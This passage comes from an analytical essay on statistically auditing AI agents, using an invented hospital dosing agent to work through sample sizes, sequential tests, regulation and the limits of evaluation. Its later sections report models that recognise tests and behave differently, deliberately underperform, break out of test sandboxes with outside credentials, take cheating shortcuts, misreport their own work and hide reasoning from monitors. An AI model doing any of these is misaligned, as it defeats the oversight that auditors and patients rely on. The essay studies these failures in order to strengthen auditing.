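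*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes two quantities that auditors can confuse: benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. A test on the 300 patients can precisely measure performance on those patients, but the hospital's claim is about everyone it will admit. Uncertainty is greater for generalized accuracy because it includes the chance involved in which questions the tester chose. In NIST's data, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

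The tests must also resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that reliability belongs to a program working in a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one environment to another. Suppose the hospital agent exceeds the limit for 1 in 500 patients with kidney failure and for nobody else. If 1% of the fictitious patients have kidney failure, the agent has a 55% chance of completing 30,000 runs without an error. If the real figure on the wards is 10%, it will exceed the limit once in 5,000 drafts, or 400 times a year, which is twice what the hospital allows. (A model that recognises a test may also behave better in every one of the 30,000 runs, and no increase in their number would correct for that.)

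Finally, the agent must stay the same throughout the test and afterwards, which is hard to guarantee when another company runs the model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, published advice for outside evaluators in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that two providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, and that a provider can change its configuration in ways that barely show in overall scores. It advises evaluators to record the model version, provider and all settings with each result.

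Test cases can also lose their value once the supplier has seen them. NAAIMES describes tuning a system on the data used for its final score as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of testing. An auditor should therefore keep a set of cases that the supplier never sees and replace any that leak.

### Comparing one audit with the next

A regulator will often want to know whether a system has got worse since the last audit. That takes many more runs than checking it against a fixed limit, because both audits are uncertain. Suppose the failure rate has doubled from 1 to 2 in 10,000. The standard formula for the number of runs in each audit is:

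n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change (the test's power). With p₁ = 0.0001 and p₂ = 0.0002, n is about 235,000. The auditor would expect about 24 failures in the first audit and 47 in the second, and would still miss one in five real doublings.

Larger changes take fewer runs to detect. Detecting the arithmetic fault imagined earlier, which raised the rate from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 5,000, would take about 87,000 runs in each audit. Detecting a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000 would take roughly 30,000.

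If the hospital still has the old version, it can save runs by testing both versions on the same patients and looking only at those where the results differ. In the best case, where the new version repeats all the old one's failures and adds as many again, about 79,000 patients would be enough to detect the doubling. This is a practical reason for the 30-day notice period in the purchase contract, because once the supplier has switched off the old version, the hospital can compare the new one only with the old audit.

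### False alarms and sequential testing

Each check at the 5% level has a 5% chance of raising an alarm about a system that hasn't changed. Over twelve quarterly checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. If each check tested four claims separately at that level, the chance would be 91%. A hospital that had suspended an agent two or three times over false alarms would soon start ignoring its auditor.

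The simple correction is to require stronger evidence at each check. Dividing the 5% among the twelve checks brings the overall chance of a false alarm back to about 5%, but each check would then need about 410,000 runs instead of 235,000 to detect a doubling.

Sequential testing is usually better. Abraham Wald, a statistician, developed the method during the Second World War, when the US military wanted to test supplies without wasting them. The tester keeps a running score and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. For the hospital agent, the score could be the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the results so far would be if the failure rate were 2 in 10,000 than if it were 1 in 10,000. It works like this:

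1. The score starts at 1.
2. Every draft above the limit doubles it.
3. Every draft within the limit lowers it very slightly, so that about 6,900 of them halve it.
4. The hospital raises an alarm if the score reaches 20.

If the true rate is 1 in 10,000 or lower, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however long the hospital continues. The hospital can check the score every day without raising that limit. If the rate were 2 in 10,000 from the start, the alarm would come after about two weeks of the hospital's real work on average.

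An auditor can also set a lower boundary and stop the test in the agent's favour if the results reach it. A fixed-length test needs roughly 80,000 runs to tell a rate of 1 in 10,000 from a rate of 2 in 10,000, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing the higher rate. A sequential test needs about 50,000 on average, though it can sometimes take longer.

After a year of good drafts, the running score will have fallen so low that it would take a long time to rise if the drafts suddenly got worse. The hospital can fix this by never letting the score drop below 1, but it then loses the lifetime guarantee and must either accept an occasional false alarm or set the threshold higher.

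### What testing alone cannot establish

Statistical testing can't establish some claims, however long it continues. Civil aviation requires fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and two 1993 papers explain why tests can't demonstrate that level of reliability for software.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, or about one failure every 10 billion hours. A tester running one copy would wait 1.1 million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would still be 114 years, and in 1993 the cost of such equipment rarely allowed more than ten copies.

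They also examine whether repeated debugging might be quicker. In one experimental program, each repair cut the failure rate by roughly the same proportion. If that continued, testers would reach the required rate after removing 23 faults, but finding the last one would take 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini found similar diminishing returns in a real command system. At the 40th failure, testing had taken 22 times as long as the average time between failures it had achieved, and by the 130th it had taken 70 times as long. Returns diminish because testers find the frequent faults first, and the rare ones take longer to find.

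Littlewood and Strigini also calculate how likely a clean record is to continue. If an observer starts with no prior knowledge and sees no failure during a test of length T, the chance of no failure during a further period t is T / (T + t). For the hospital agent, 30,000 clean drafts would give only an even chance that the next 30,000, or less than six days' work, are also clean. The chance of a clean year would be about 1.5%. This is consistent with the 95% limit, under which the failure rate is probably below 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a hospital that drafts 2 million orders a year would still have about 200 failures a year.

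Repairing a system weakens the test evidence for it. Because a fix can introduce a new fault, and nobody can say how bad that fault could be at worst, Littlewood and Strigini see no way to become confident in the fix except another long period without failure. If the hospital agent fails in run 29,000 and the start-up repairs it, the 28,999 clean runs apply only to the version before the repair.

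Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in service but can be tested quickly. Many office-like agents are of that kind, and running more copies of them costs little. Testing can easily cover the dose claim, but not a claim of no more than one unapproved order in ten years. That rate amounts to 1 in 20 million, so the auditor would need 60 million clean runs, which would keep those 100 copies busy for over a year. The supplier would have replaced the model long before they finished. An agent that controls a power grid from second to second would be close to the aircraft in the original argument.

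### What regulators of critical software require instead

Regulators can't rely on tests alone, so they also ask how engineers built the software. In civil aviation, the standard DO-178C requires developers to trace each requirement through to the code and, for the most critical software, to test its decision logic very thoroughly. The standard gives no guidance on predicting reliability from measures of development, explaining that available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed" (quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*). IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing, most strongly for its highest safety level, but states that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

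These requirements have let regulators approve systems they could not fully verify. *Design for Validation* reports that Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320 even though Brian Perry, the authority's head of avionics, conceded that the aircraft's software could not be fully verified. Researchers have also struggled to show how much safety the most expensive coverage tests add.

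Littlewood and Strigini are sceptical of arguments from good practice. If a method has succeeded in all n projects where it was used, and nobody knew anything about it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1) / (n + 2). A start-up with ten sound releases would therefore have about an 8% chance of failing with the eleventh, assuming the eleventh is like the others.

A hospital also cannot simply multiply the error rates of its safeguards. If the agent exceeds the limit in 1 draft in 10,000 and pharmacists miss 5% of such errors in general, then 1 wrong order in 200,000 reaches a ward only if pharmacists catch the agent's errors as reliably as anyone else's. In experiments that Littlewood and Strigini cite, teams wrote separate versions of the same program so that one could catch another's faults. Reliability improved, but by much less than if the versions had failed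 independently, partly because the same inputs were hard for everybody. A chart that misleads the agent may well mislead the pharmacist too, and a second AI model might do no better.

Regulators can apply the aviation approach to the conventional software around a language model, but they can't simply transfer it to the model itself, because nobody can trace a requirement to particular weights. This is another reason to enforce human approval in the ordering software, where an engineer can inspect the rule, and to limit claims about the agent to those that a test of practical size could refute.

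### Current guidance, and what it leaves out

Statistical advice for AI evaluators is recent and voluntary. NAAIMES recommends that evaluators use a power analysis to choose the number of test items, run several trials of each, and report standard errors or intervals. NIST opened a draft of similar practices for comment in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft, which is meant for deployers and outside evaluators as well as developers.

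NIST's February report also recommends a family of statistical models (generalized linear mixed models) that separate each question's difficulty from the system's ability. When NIST tried them on 22 language models and three benchmarks, the mixed models often gave narrower intervals than simple averages, though they require more assumptions. They can also separate two kinds of unreliability. The language models averaged roughly 83% on each of two sets of tasks, but on one set a model's answers to the same question were more consistent. A similar difference would matter to an auditor in the hospital, because an agent that fails 1% of the time on every patient needs a different repair from one that always fails on 1 patient in 100.

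However, this guidance largely does not cover alignment checks of agents. NAAIMES excludes evaluations of agents and "propensity evaluations", which measure how likely a system is to behave in a certain way. It notes that many of its practices still apply to agents, and refers readers elsewhere for the rest. A regulator who wrote "in accordance with NAAIMES guidance" into a mandate would therefore be citing a document about what models can do. Another NIST draft, from August 2026, does cover agents. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), it offers organisations a four-stage method for building their own assessments.

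### What should trigger a new check

The simplest trigger for a new test is a fixed schedule. It needs no judgement, everyone can plan for it, and a regulator can see at once whether a hospital has complied. But the schedule has no connection to anything that happens to the system. Other triggers respond to events, and each depends on somebody noticing the event.

| Trigger | What it is good at catching | What it misses | Who knows first |
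|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Slow change; outdated tests | Anything between two dates | Everyone |
| Change of model | New faults in all kinds of work | Updates that nobody announces | Developer |
| Change of use | Patients, tools or rules that the tests never covered | Gradual spread without a decision | Deployer |
| Incident | Failures that nobody had imagined | Harm that nobody reports | Staff or patients |
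| Drift in monitoring data | Unannounced changes | Rare failures; a fault present from the start | Deployer |

"Drift" means a gradual change in a system's inputs or results. For example, the hospital might begin to admit more patients with kidney failure, without anyone changing the agent. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects views on drift for NIST from three workshops and 87 papers. Practitioners found drift difficult to detect, partly because they often learn the correct answers late or never. They wanted agreed baselines, and thresholds for when a deviation should lead to a review. The paper lists how often to monitor as an open question, so a legislator who writes "every year" or "every quarter" is not following an established finding.

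Deployers can partly overcome this difficulty by tracking a common event whose rate tends to change along with that of the rare failure. Suppose pharmacists normally reject 2% of the agent's drafts, or about 110 a day, give or take 10. If the share rose to 3%, the count would jump to 165 and the hospital would notice the same day, whereas detecting a doubling of dose errors by counting the errors would take weeks. The rejection rate might also change because a strict new pharmacist has arrived, so a change should lead to an investigation and not to an automatic shutdown. A fall should be investigated too, since it could mean that the pharmacists have stopped reading the drafts.

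To detect unannounced updates, a hospital could run the same 200 fictitious patients every night and compare the drafts with earlier ones. This could reveal that the model had changed, but it wouldn't prove anything about an error rate of 1 in 10,000.

### Which changes count under EU and US rules

Requiring a new audit after every change would be unworkable, since someone may edit an agent's instructions every week. The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment (the check that a product meets the Act's requirements before sale) when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". This is a change, made after the system goes on the market or into service, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk AI or alter its intended purpose.

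Extending the hypothetical agent from adults to children would clearly be a substantial change, because it would alter the agent's intended purpose. A new model version is harder to classify. Whether it affects compliance depends on how the agent behaves with it, and often nobody can know that without running the tests the rule is supposed to trigger. The provider also makes the first judgement, and a new assessment requires time and money from it. A mandate would be safer if it treated a new model version as a substantial change until a short standard test showed otherwise.

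The Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn in use. Changes to such a system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the documents for the first assessment.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has developed the same idea further for medical devices. Since a change in the law in December 2022, a manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with its device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer may make the changes described in it without a new application each time. The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, which it finalised in December 2024, divides a plan into three parts:

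- a description of the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make;
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, with the criteria that each one must meet;
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will control the risks.

If the hospital agent were a medical device, its plan might allow the start-up to revise the instructions for reading kidney results. The protocol would require the start-up to test the new instructions on 78,000 drafts, with at most three above the limit, and to keep the old instructions if the new ones failed. The scheme's main attraction is that the regulator would settle the test and the pass mark before anyone had a commercial reason to weaken them.

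It suits a manufacturer that controls its own product. The start-up can't describe in advance what the large company will change in its next general-purpose model, because the large company may not know either. "Replace the model with its successor" is hardly a specific change. A plan could still fix the tests that any successor must pass, but the regulator would then rely almost entirely on those tests, with all their limits.

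### Annual audits and the pace of releases

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in 2026 that the leading model stayed in the lead for a median of about seven weeks. At that rate, about seven models would take the lead between one annual audit and the next. This comparison somewhat overstates the problem for a hospital, which does not need to change supplier whenever another company moves ahead and can insist on a fixed version. It is fairer for a bank or a start-up that always wants the best model available.

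Auditing the whole organisation every seven weeks would exhaust everyone involved, and much of the work would be wasted because a hospital's chain of responsibility doesn't change with every model. Only the automated tests need repeating that often. After each release, a supplier could run them within days and send the results to the auditor, who would spend the annual visit on the parts of the audit that require people.

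### A schedule for the hospital agent

The hospital's own records can provide much of the evidence. Software can compare every real draft with the dose limit, so the hospital doesn't need to estimate the error rate from a sample. The claim about truthful reports allows at most 1 misstatement in 1,000, and supporting it takes 3,000 clean reports. With 30 wards and three shifts a day, the hospital would have those in about 33 days. Staged tests are for new versions and for situations that are rare on the wards or too dangerous to wait for.

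Some of these can be quite small. A few dozen runs would have exposed the jump in rule-breaking that one model showed when researchers moved a rule into an internal document. An edit to the agent's instructions therefore calls for a quick test of a few hundred staged cases, since the aim is to catch gross damage. Here is a possible schedule, with invented numbers throughout:

| When | What to run | How much | What stops the agent or the change |
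|---|---|---|---|
| Before first use | Drafts for a realistic mix of patients; cases with the pharmacist away; stop drills | 78,000 drafts; 300 cases; 30 drills | More than 3 drafts above the limit, or any critical failure |
| During use | Automatic checks of doses, approvals and shift reports | Every draft and report | A running score of 20, or any critical failure |
| Every night | The same fictitious patients | 200 drafts | Nothing automatic; a marked change leads to an investigation |
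| Before an edit to instructions, tools or permissions | Staged cases, a short dose test and a review of permissions | 300 cases; 3,000 drafts | Any critical failure, or any draft above the limit |
| Before a new model version | The first-use tests, on the old and new versions side by side | 78,000 drafts from each | The first-use criteria, or a clear deterioration |
| Before a new group of patients | A revised safety case and the first-use tests for that group | 78,000 drafts | The first-use criteria |
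| After a critical incident | Variations on what went wrong, once the start-up has repaired it | 300 cases, plus the tests for an edit or a new model | Any recurrence |
| Every year | An outside audit with unseen cases, deliberate errors for the pharmacists to catch, and a review of the year's results | 78,000 drafts, plus interviews and records | The first-use criteria, or missing records |

The 30 stop drills are weak evidence. Even if the agent passes them all, they show only that it ignores fewer than about 1 stop order in 10. For stronger assurance, the hospital would have software cut off the agent's account five seconds after the order, so that stopping no longer depended on the agent.

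In a year with two new model versions and twelve edits, the schedule requires about 500,000 simulated drafts, a quarter as many as the agent writes for real patients. At five cents each, they would cost $25,000. Writing realistic simulated patients would cost more, and so would replacing those that leak. Hospitals that use the same agent could share that work, as long as each tested with its own mix of patients and its own rules.

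## What present methods cannot establish

The hypothetical hospital would learn a great deal about doses from the 500,000 simulated drafts in that schedule. It would learn less about how the agent behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and almost nothing about whether the agent has aims that nobody gave it. Governments increasingly want evidence on all three.

### Four kinds of claim

| Claim | Can current tests establish it? | Main difficulty | In the invented hospital |
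|---|---|---|---|
| Errors or bias stay within a limit | Yes | Test cases may not resemble real patients | The agent exceeds dose limits no more often for women than for men |
| The system has an ability | Yes | Little, since one clear success settles it | The agent can find and use a password left in a chart |
| The system lacks an ability | Only in part | A better tester might have succeeded | The agent can't get around the limits on its account |
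| The system has no hidden objective and doesn't deceive | No | A system that conceals can pass every test | The agent isn't working to avoid replacement |

An auditor can check a limit on errors or bias by running enough realistic cases and counting. Seth and Sankarapu name Singapore's AI Verify, a set of tests with a questionnaire, as the best existing example, because it mostly tests properties that anyone can measure from a system's outputs. Showing that a system has an ability is even easier, because one success is enough. If the hospital's agent logs in once with a password that a tester left in a chart, it has that ability even if it fails in every later test.

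It is much harder to show that a system lacks an ability than to show that it has one, because a failed attempt may only mean that the tester asked in the wrong way. The system may also deliberately do badly on the test. O'Brien's policy report *Evaluation Awareness* uses the usual term for this, "sandbagging".

Such tests also need a pass mark. When expert teams used Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in a biology exercise in 2026, none of their reports scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic judged that the model had not reached its second threshold for biological danger. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agrees but complains that nobody knows what score would have reversed the judgement.

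Another of Anthropic's thresholds was whether Claude was doubling the pace of the company's own AI research. Anthropic said it believed Mythos 5.2 was not. The estimate thezvi quotes was 1.88 times, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, so the data could not rule out a doubling. The day after the release, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A hospital regulator who asked suppliers to prove that an agent lacked some ability would have the same problem, and should at least set the cutoff score before anyone runs the test.

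### The audit gap

Setting a pass mark would not help verify a claim that an agent has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu's 2026 position paper focuses on how far such claims go beyond the available evidence. For each law or guideline, they compare the level of access its evidence requires with the level independent verifiers can routinely obtain. If the evidence requires more access than verifiers can obtain, the difference is the audit gap.

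They coded 21 instruments in this way. Seventeen are laws, codes and guidelines from 13 jurisdictions. The other four, included for comparison, are a 2019 recommendation by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a United Nations resolution, a vetoed Californian bill and the AI companies' own safety frameworks. Green means verifiers already have enough access, amber means special arrangements could close the gap, and red means the law presupposes access that verifiers don't have at any scale. Sixteen instruments came out amber and three red: California's SB 53, the vetoed bill, and the EU AI Act's articles on human oversight and conformity assessment. Only Singapore's instrument was even partly green, and the UN resolution received no colour.

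Under the EU's article on human oversight, the people who oversee a high-risk system should be able to "correctly interpret" its output, but the article sets no standard for a correct interpretation. The invented start-up could highlight the words in a patient's chart that supposedly led to each dose. That might satisfy the article even if the highlighted words had little to do with how the model reached its answer.

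The coding involves a lot of judgement. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 rows against the legal texts and used secondary sources for the rest. They assign SB 53 and South Korea's AI Basic Act the same level of access, but colour SB 53 red and the South Korean law amber. They chose red because they read SB 53's reports on catastrophic risk as implying that a developer can show the absence of hidden objectives. A company can describe how it assesses a risk without claiming to have shown this, so part of the gap comes from their reading. They also write that SB 53 has no civil penalties, although it allows penalties of up to $1 million. Both authors work at Lexsi Labs, a company that might benefit if regulators demanded the technical evidence they propose.

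Their overall finding is more robust than the individual colour ratings. Even if five of the most debatable amber rows turned green for everything measurable, there would still be no instrument whose every claim a verifier could check. They also concede that part of the gap may be deliberate, since regulators in other fields often examine a company's procedures because nobody can verify the outcome. The Illinois audit, which came too late for their inventory, takes this approach and avoids much of the audit gap because it requires very little proof about the model itself.

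### Two agents with the same record

Suppose one agent has a hidden objective and conceals it perfectly whenever anyone tests it, and another has no such objective. Both will produce the same test results, so an auditor can't tell from the results which agent the hospital has bought. This is the paper's central argument, and it doesn't depend on the coding.

Put as a probability, an auditor who began with a 1% suspicion that the hospital's agent was concealing something would still have a 1% suspicion after 30,000 clean tests, because either agent was certain to pass. Perfect concealment is a strong assumption, though. If a concealing agent slipped in 1 test out of 10,000, it would have only a 5% chance of a clean record, and the auditor's suspicion would fall to about 0.05%:

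0.01 × 0.05 / (0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 0.0005

So a large test programme is worth something against an agent that conceals imperfectly. The trouble is that nobody knows the slip rate of an agent that nobody has caught. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests an indirect approach, which is to measure the skills that concealment would require, such as noticing an audit and planning without leaving suspicious reasoning behind. If a model is bad at these, its clean record deserves more trust. (A model could presumably do badly on those tests on purpose as well.)

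Seth and Sankarapu want laws to hold measurable claims and claims of absence to different standards of proof. They would also have developers and outside testers experiment with three kinds of evidence from inside the model:

- a linear probe that predicts from the model's activations whether a prompt calls for the behaviour in question;
- "activation patching", in which researchers replace activations at chosen points to find the parts of the model that produce the behaviour;
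- a comparison of the model before and after its safety training, to show that the training created the internal pattern.

An outside verifier would reproduce each result in a sealed computing environment, within a fixed computing limit of perhaps one advanced chip for a day, and publish the outcome even if the reproduction failed. The verifier or another independent body would set the minimum scores. A probe, for instance, would need a score of 0.95, meaning that it ranks a case with the property above a case without it 95% of the time.

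This proposal covers only claims that a verifier can decide from test cases, such as a claim that the model refuses to give detailed help with biological weapons. It excludes the claim that a model has no hidden objective, although claims like that are the paper's main reason for looking inside models. A probe also has to learn from labelled examples, and nobody can label examples of an objective that hasn't been found.

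Seth and Sankarapu ask for voluntary trials instead of a legal duty because they consider the methods immature. Sealed environments can already handle probes on models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but not the full procedure on models with more than 405 billion. They would revise their view if two or three years of trials showed that internal evidence was no better than well-designed behavioural tests at telling an aligned model from a subtly misaligned one.

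A hospital can also limit what the agent can do, whatever its objectives are. Some researchers base whole safety cases on such controls. Seth and Sankarapu reply that controls do not establish what many laws require. They are right, but controls can determine whether an order can reach a ward without a pharmacist, which is what matters to the patient.

### Models that recognise a test

Recent models often notice when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This alone can lead a model to behave differently in a test, even if it has no hidden objective.

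Anthropic had an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state go through automated audits of Mythos 5.2, and an AI judge then scored each transcript. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports the newest figure: in 43% of transcripts, the judge concluded that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a substantive choice. The share was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But the Mythos 5.2 system card, where the developer reports its tests, gives little idea of whether those choices became safer or less safe, or by how much.

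Without that information, good results on the same card are hard to interpret. Anthropic put Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened test environment, most of which it could solve only by breaking out. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model used files or credentials from outside the environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted version, Fable 5.2, also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. The rate may have fallen because the model has become much better at respecting boundaries or because it has become better at recognising tests.

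One independent experiment suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut that counted as cheating, and the model took it in 34% of runs. Adding one sentence that identified the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour lowered the rate to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single environment, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

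Counting how often a model mentions that it is being tested can give a false impression of progress. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found such mentions in 16% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The model may still recognise tests but mention them less often. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites UK AISI's finding that spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3% between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, while the share of tests that the model could identify when asked afterwards rose from 12.5% to 45.5%.

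Hospitals can't avoid the problem by changing supplier. In June 2026, Chow reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the US level in a few months.

Researchers disagree about how much models change their behaviour when they recognise that they are being tested, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) sets out the conflicting results. Knecht and colleagues found that inserting thoughts about being tested into the reasoning of openly available models had little effect on their answers. Aranguri and Bloom found that such thoughts made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more requests. In an experiment by Schoen and colleagues, models that reasoned about being tested took fewer covert actions.

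Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings in an OpenAI safety test and at similar moments in real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

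A model's belief about the purpose of the test seems to have affected its results more than whether it noticed the test. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, and in 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their inputs. In a further experiment, Hsu and Arnesen found that telling a model about the test made no significant difference, but naming the right or the wrong purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. They matched test cases to real ones only approximately, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

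OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* points out that models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use. Such a test could rank two suppliers' agents correctly and still give the wrong failure rate for both. The ranking would be enough for a hospital choosing between agents, but a regulator enforcing a maximum failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would need the rate itself to be accurate.

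### What recognition does to the dose limit

If the hospital's agent completes 30,000 test drafts without exceeding a dose limit, the usual rule (3 divided by the number of tests) supports a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. Now suppose the agent recognises 90% of the drafts as tests, and that its behaviour in those says nothing about its behaviour on the wards. Only 3,000 drafts still count:

limit ≈ 3 / (30,000 × (1 − 0.9)) = 3 / 3,000 = 1 in 1,000

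With 2 million drafts a year, the hospital had hoped to rule out more than 200 over-limit drafts, but it could no longer rule out 2,000. To get back to the original limit, it would need 300,000 clean tests, or 3 million if the agent recognised 99% of the tests. If the agent recognised 43%, as in Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, the limit with the original number of tests would be about 1 in 5,700.

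Nobody can precisely measure the share of test cases that the agent recognises as tests, because the result depends on whether the auditor reads the agent's reasoning, asks it afterwards or examines its activations. The drafts it writes without recognising a test are also unlikely to be a representative sample. A routine painkiller order looks the same in a test as on a ward, but a case in which the pharmacist disappears just as an urgent order arrives looks staged. The agent may therefore recognise nearly all of the cases that the hospital most wants to learn from.

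The assumption that tests provide no evidence once the agent recognises them is too pessimistic for doses. An agent usually gets a dose wrong because it has misread something, and knowing that it is being tested may not help it read correctly. The assumption is more plausible for the emergency release, where the agent makes a choice. If Hsu and Arnesen's result carried over to hospitals, the tests would make the agent look worse than it is.

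For doses, the hospital can avoid most of the problem by counting errors in real drafts. For the emergency release, it could compare staged cases with the closest real ones and report the difference to its auditor. Test cases built from the hospital's own records would also be harder to recognise, but small inconsistencies in the simulated software can still reveal them, as Infobae reports from OpenAI's account. OpenAI adds that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so a mandate would have to fund repeated work to keep the tests realistic.

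### Reasoning that testers can no longer rely on

Much of the evidence about whether a model recognizes a test, and about why it broke a rule, comes from its chain of thought. This evidence is useful only as long as the written reasoning is readable and reasonably complete. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported that the model's written reasoning was a good reflection of what it did next. But by June 2026, in its card for Mythos 5, Anthropic described reasoning that was denser and harder to interpret, and an awareness of tests that the model did not always put into words. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought, and a model with that control could leave out whatever a monitor is looking for.

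A mandate that listed the chain of thought as approved evidence might approve something that stops being useful with the next model. A regulator could instead require a new check of its usefulness at each release. For the invented agent, the start-up could take 500 logged cases, remove the agent's last action from each, and ask reviewers to predict it from the preceding reasoning. If the reviewers were right 95% of the time for one version and 60% for the next, the auditor would know to rely on the action log and stop treating clean reasoning as reassuring. This test would still miss a model that wrote misleading reasoning only rarely.

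### Tests that measure something else

A test can be large and realistic and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure, and AI tests often have too little of it. In a 2025 review of 445 language model benchmarks, Bean and colleagues found recurring weaknesses in what the benchmarks were meant to measure, in their tasks and in their scoring. These weaknesses undermined the conclusions people drew from the benchmarks.

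*Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, by Ryan, reports an example Anthropic gave in November 2026. A model that refuses every question about suicide will do very well on a test that counts refusals, but it will fail people in a crisis. The hospital's dose claim could likewise reward an agent that sent every difficult chart back to the pharmacist. Anthropic recommends that testers also count how often a model rejects harmless requests. It warns that results can change with the order of the answer options, and that single questions miss harm a user can draw out over several messages.

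OpenAI's test of warnings seems to have had a validity problem too. If a model's score depends heavily on whether it guesses the examiner's purpose, the test partly measures how well the model guesses.

People can also misjudge a test that is working. Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated on another benchmark. In the few runs that the automatic grader marked as cheating, the model's account of its work was so convincing that peralice at first suspected errors in the grader. On closer inspection, the account described using numbers that differed from those in the model's code. Anthropic sensibly recommends checking AI graders against human experts, but in this case the human nearly overruled a grader that was right.

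An auditor can check a test by running it on systems with known faults. The invented start-up could build one version of the agent without the rule about the emergency release and another with an instruction to use it whenever the pharmacist is slow. If those versions score about the same as the normal one, the test isn't measuring whether the agent follows the rule. This check would take an afternoon, and a regulator could require it before accepting any new test, but it wouldn't prove that the test catches faults nobody thought to build in.

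### Tasks too long to test

A more practical difficulty is measuring performance on long tasks. METR, a non-profit, measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In May 2026 it said that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks longer than that.

Models have since taken on much longer tasks. According to METR's report on Mythos 5.2, as quoted by thezvi, the model solved a clear majority of an internal set of research tasks, each representing about a month of unpublished academic work. METR still had to hedge its main conclusions. It thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research at Anthropic, but said it was uncertain. To thezvi, the evidence looked close to anecdotal.

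Suppose the invented hospital let a later version of its agent manage a patient's medicines throughout a three-week stay, with about 200 drafts per stay. To support a claim that fewer than 1 stay in 100 goes badly, the hospital would need 300 clean stays. Software could simulate those quickly, but a doctor would have to judge each stay as a whole, since every order can be within its limit while the treatment is wrong. At four hours a stay, the reviews would take 1,200 hours. Supporting a claim of a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take 120,000 hours, or about 67 years of one doctor's work.

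The hospital can't calculate the answer from single drafts either. An error rate of 1 in 10,000 per draft would affect about 2% of stays if errors were independent. But an agent that records the wrong weight on the first day may use it for three weeks, so errors might affect fewer patients, but each much more seriously. A simulated stay also needs nurses, laboratory results and a patient who responds to treatment, and the agent could detect that any of these is artificial.

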